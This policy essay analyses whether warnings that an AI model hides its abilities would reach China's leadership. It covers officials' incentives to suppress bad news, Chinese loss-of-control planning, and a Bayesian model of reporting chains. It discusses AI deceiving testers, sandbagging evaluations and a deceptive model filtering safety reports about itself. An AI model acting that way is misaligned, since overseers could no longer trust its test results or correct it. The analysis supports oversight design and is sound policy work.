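Xi has said repeatedly that people must control AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he said much the same at the White House on September 24, while Trump argued against restrictions.

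These statements make a warning politically acceptable. An engineer who reports that a model hides its abilities can present the report as carrying out Xi's instructions, and a superior who suppresses it takes a risk. Xi's words may therefore lower k, the penalty for bringing bad news in the dam inspector's decision.

The same words also give every laboratory a reason to show that its AI is under control. If the leader says that AI must always be under control, a laboratory that reports that a model may not be is admitting that it has failed him. Officials would want to report that they had set up monitoring, held drills and trained staff, all of which they can do without finding any dangerous models. A laboratory head who wanted to finish a model on time could quote other parts of Xi's speech, where he described AI as an engine of growth and a "rare, historic opportunity", and promised that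 "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

Xi's campaign against rural poverty shows how a leader's sincere priority can produce false success. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) recount in *Spirals of Delusion* that Xi long presented the campaign as a signature victory, helped by big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by pushing people out of their rural homes and into city apartments, where some fell back into poverty. Xi later acknowledged such cases and questioned whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach.

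The campaign involved concealment, but the bad news eventually reached Xi. Poor families were still visible after officials had moved them, whereas a model that hides its abilities might leave no evidence for a later inspector to find.

Xi's concern would probably have the most effect on warnings about other people's models. The Straits Times reports that on September 13, 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He may well be right, and the warning embarrassed no Chinese laboratory. An engineer could likewise expect evidence that a competitor's model was deceptive to be well received. If several Chinese laboratories tested one another's models, the leader could use their rivalry, but a single merged program would have no rivals inside the country.

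### Would the ruler's own danger be enough?

Loss of control threatens a dictator at least as much as anyone else. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Chinese Communist Party's. Thorbecke sees Xi's interest in keeping order as an opportunity for cooperation with the United States. The Straits Times argues from Chinese regulations and speeches that the authorities take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it.

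The planning goes back at least to September 2024, when an official framework said it could not rule out future AI that replicated itself and sought power. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the danger to human survival. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at a state academy, has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend development of especially dangerous AI. These documents are better evidence of how seriously experts and regulators have thought about the danger than of what Xi would do about a particular model.

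Other analysts emphasize Beijing's haste. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that Beijing's desire to speed up progress has invited disaster before. Sheehan and Singer, who take the Chinese interest in loss of control seriously, judged in October 2025 that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions.

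Even if a leader takes the danger very seriously, his subordinates don't automatically share his incentives. A catastrophe would hurt the head of a laboratory too, but everyone else would share the loss, and it might never happen. He would suffer much of the harm from a delay himself, and soon. He can fear loss of control as much as the leader does and still decide that a particular result looks like the product of a badly designed test.

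Rivalry with the United States makes raising the alarm riskier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, and Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some such warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. A Chinese engineer who recommended a pause could sound as if she were repeating an American argument. She would be safer describing the finding as a defect her team could fix. That might get her more processor time, but she would no longer be suggesting that the leader has a decision to make.

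The leader has some reason to want full reports of safety failures. A deceptive model could fail in military or government use, and China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so a failure that spread abroad could come up in a conversation with the American president. But a subordinate still has to guess whether the leader would rather hear about a problem before a launch or have the launch go ahead on time, and the public record supports either guess.

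### Eric Xu's doubt

Chinese engineers may have little to report. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested to journalists in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, that American developers, with their massive computing power, might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). He concluded that the Chinese "may need to speed up their pace" until they could perceive it too, while balancing development against risk.

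*‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behavior because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. If that is right, the small number of public reports from China is weak evidence of concealment.

But Chinese models, including ROME and Moonshot's Kimi K3, have already misbehaved in relevant ways. The dangers Xu had in mind may require stronger models than these, but apparently a model doesn't need to be stronger to deceive a tester. According to Thorbecke, Qian has also argued that many people in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

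Xu's recommendation is harder to defend than his premise. A developer could look for deception in its present models before building stronger ones, and it would be better prepared if it did. Huawei also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it is the main Chinese supplier of computing equipment for training advanced models. (Demand already exceeds what it can produce, so it hardly needs to drum up business.)

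Xu added that most Chinese models are open source, which makes China's progress relatively transparent, as IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports. This is a fair point about models that companies have released, since outsiders can download one and run the engineer's 80 tasks themselves. They can't do this while a model is still in training, or if a state program never releases it.

His doubt could affect reporting. If people in the ministry believe that Chinese models are too weak to deceive anyone, they will attribute the difference between 11 and 19 to difficulty. The engineer would then need stronger evidence to convince them, and she would have to ask the same people for the processor time to gather it.

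### Beliefs that come back to the leader

Farrell and colleagues describe how AI could make a leader's misjudgments worse. Democracies and autocracies both need feedback to discover that a policy is failing, and democracies get some of it from elections, protests and a free press. An autocrat who relies on machine learning instead may get back his own assumptions, because his ideology influences what the system looks for, what data it is trained on and how officials interpret the results.

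One of their examples is a system that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records. If the police have mostly arrested members of one group, the system will flag more of that group, the police will arrest them, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the system works. People in a democracy can protest such a system, though they may not succeed. In an autocracy, the software can reproduce the officials' prejudice with nobody in a position to point it out.

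A ministry could create a similar loop with safety reports. Suppose it receives more of them than anyone can read and has a language model choose which items go to the leader's advisers. To train this model, the ministry uses its officials' past choices. If the officials left out 80 of the last 100 alarming items, the model will learn to leave out about four in five. The ministry would have automated its own caution, and the results would look impartial because a computer had produced them. (Farrell and colleagues did not discuss this case, so it is an extension of their argument.)

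If the ministry used the laboratory's newest model for the job, a model that may be hiding its abilities would control whether anyone found out.

Their essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, shortly before chatbots became widely popular, and mainly addressed what rulers believe about society. Today's models could also improve upward reporting. A system that read all of a laboratory's raw transcripts might notice the difference between the engineer's two sets within minutes, and unlike the engineer, it would not risk a promotion by reporting it. A technical office under the leader could run it without going through the laboratory head.

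Someone would still have to decide how suspicious a pattern must be before the system raises an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect autocrats to swing between too many false alarms and too many missed threats. A leader might lower the threshold after a scare and raise it when alarms delayed launches. The leader's preferences would then determine what he heard, much as they do when people write the reports.

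### What silence should tell a leader

Most months, the leader of such a program would hear nothing alarming. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and that nobody ever raises a false alarm. Let a be the share of true warnings that reach him. After hearing nothing, he should put the chance of danger at

0.2(1 − a) / [0.2(1 − a) + 0.8].

The result depends heavily on the reporting chain:

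| Success rate of each of five hand-offs | True warnings that arrive | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 19% |
| 80% | 33% | 14% |
| 90% | 59% | 9% |
| 98% | 90% | 2% |

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 programs have dangerous models. If 33% of true warnings arrive, no warning arrives from 134 of the dangerous programs or from any of the 800 safe ones. About 14% of the programs with no warning (134 of 934) are then dangerous. If 90% of true warnings arrive, that share is about 2% (20 of 820).

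A leader who overestimates his subordinates' honesty can badly underestimate the danger. If he thinks 90% of warnings reach him but only 33% do, then when he hears none he will put the risk at 2% instead of 14%. The lack of warnings won't correct his mistake, because he expects none from a safe program.

Repeated silence can mislead the dictator further. Suppose he starts with a 20% estimate that a program is dangerous, hears no warnings for ten months, and treats each month as a new test with a 33% chance of revealing any danger. He would conclude that the risk had fallen to about 0.5%. That is correct if warnings fail for unrelated reasons each month. But suppose some laboratory heads block every warning and others block none, so that warnings always get through from one third of dangerous programs and never from the rest. Then he learns nothing from the silence after the first month, and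 the risk is still 14%.

False alarms complicate the picture in an interesting way. Imagine an open program that passes on 90% of true warnings and also raises a false alarm about 20% of safe models. Compare it with a fearful one that passes on 33% of true warnings and raises a false alarm about only 2% of safe models. With the same 20% starting point:

| | Open program | Fearful program |
|---|---|---|
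| Chance of danger after a warning | 53% | 80% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 3% | 15% |

A leader who punishes false alarms would find that the warnings he received were usually right, and might conclude that the policy was working. But he would not hear about the problems people were too afraid to report, so months without warnings would not show that the program was safe. He should take any warning that does reach him very seriously, because it has got past several people with reasons to stop it.

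The leader should also have someone check for problems when none are reported to him. An outside team could repeat the engineer's 80 tasks, add more, and compare the scores. To test his reporting chain, he could have a trusted office secretly plant faults in test versions of the model and count how many he hears about. If three out of ten reached him, he could roughly estimate that the chain delivers 30% of warnings. Staff who learned about these trials might start reporting every odd result in case it was planted, and some of those results would be real faults.
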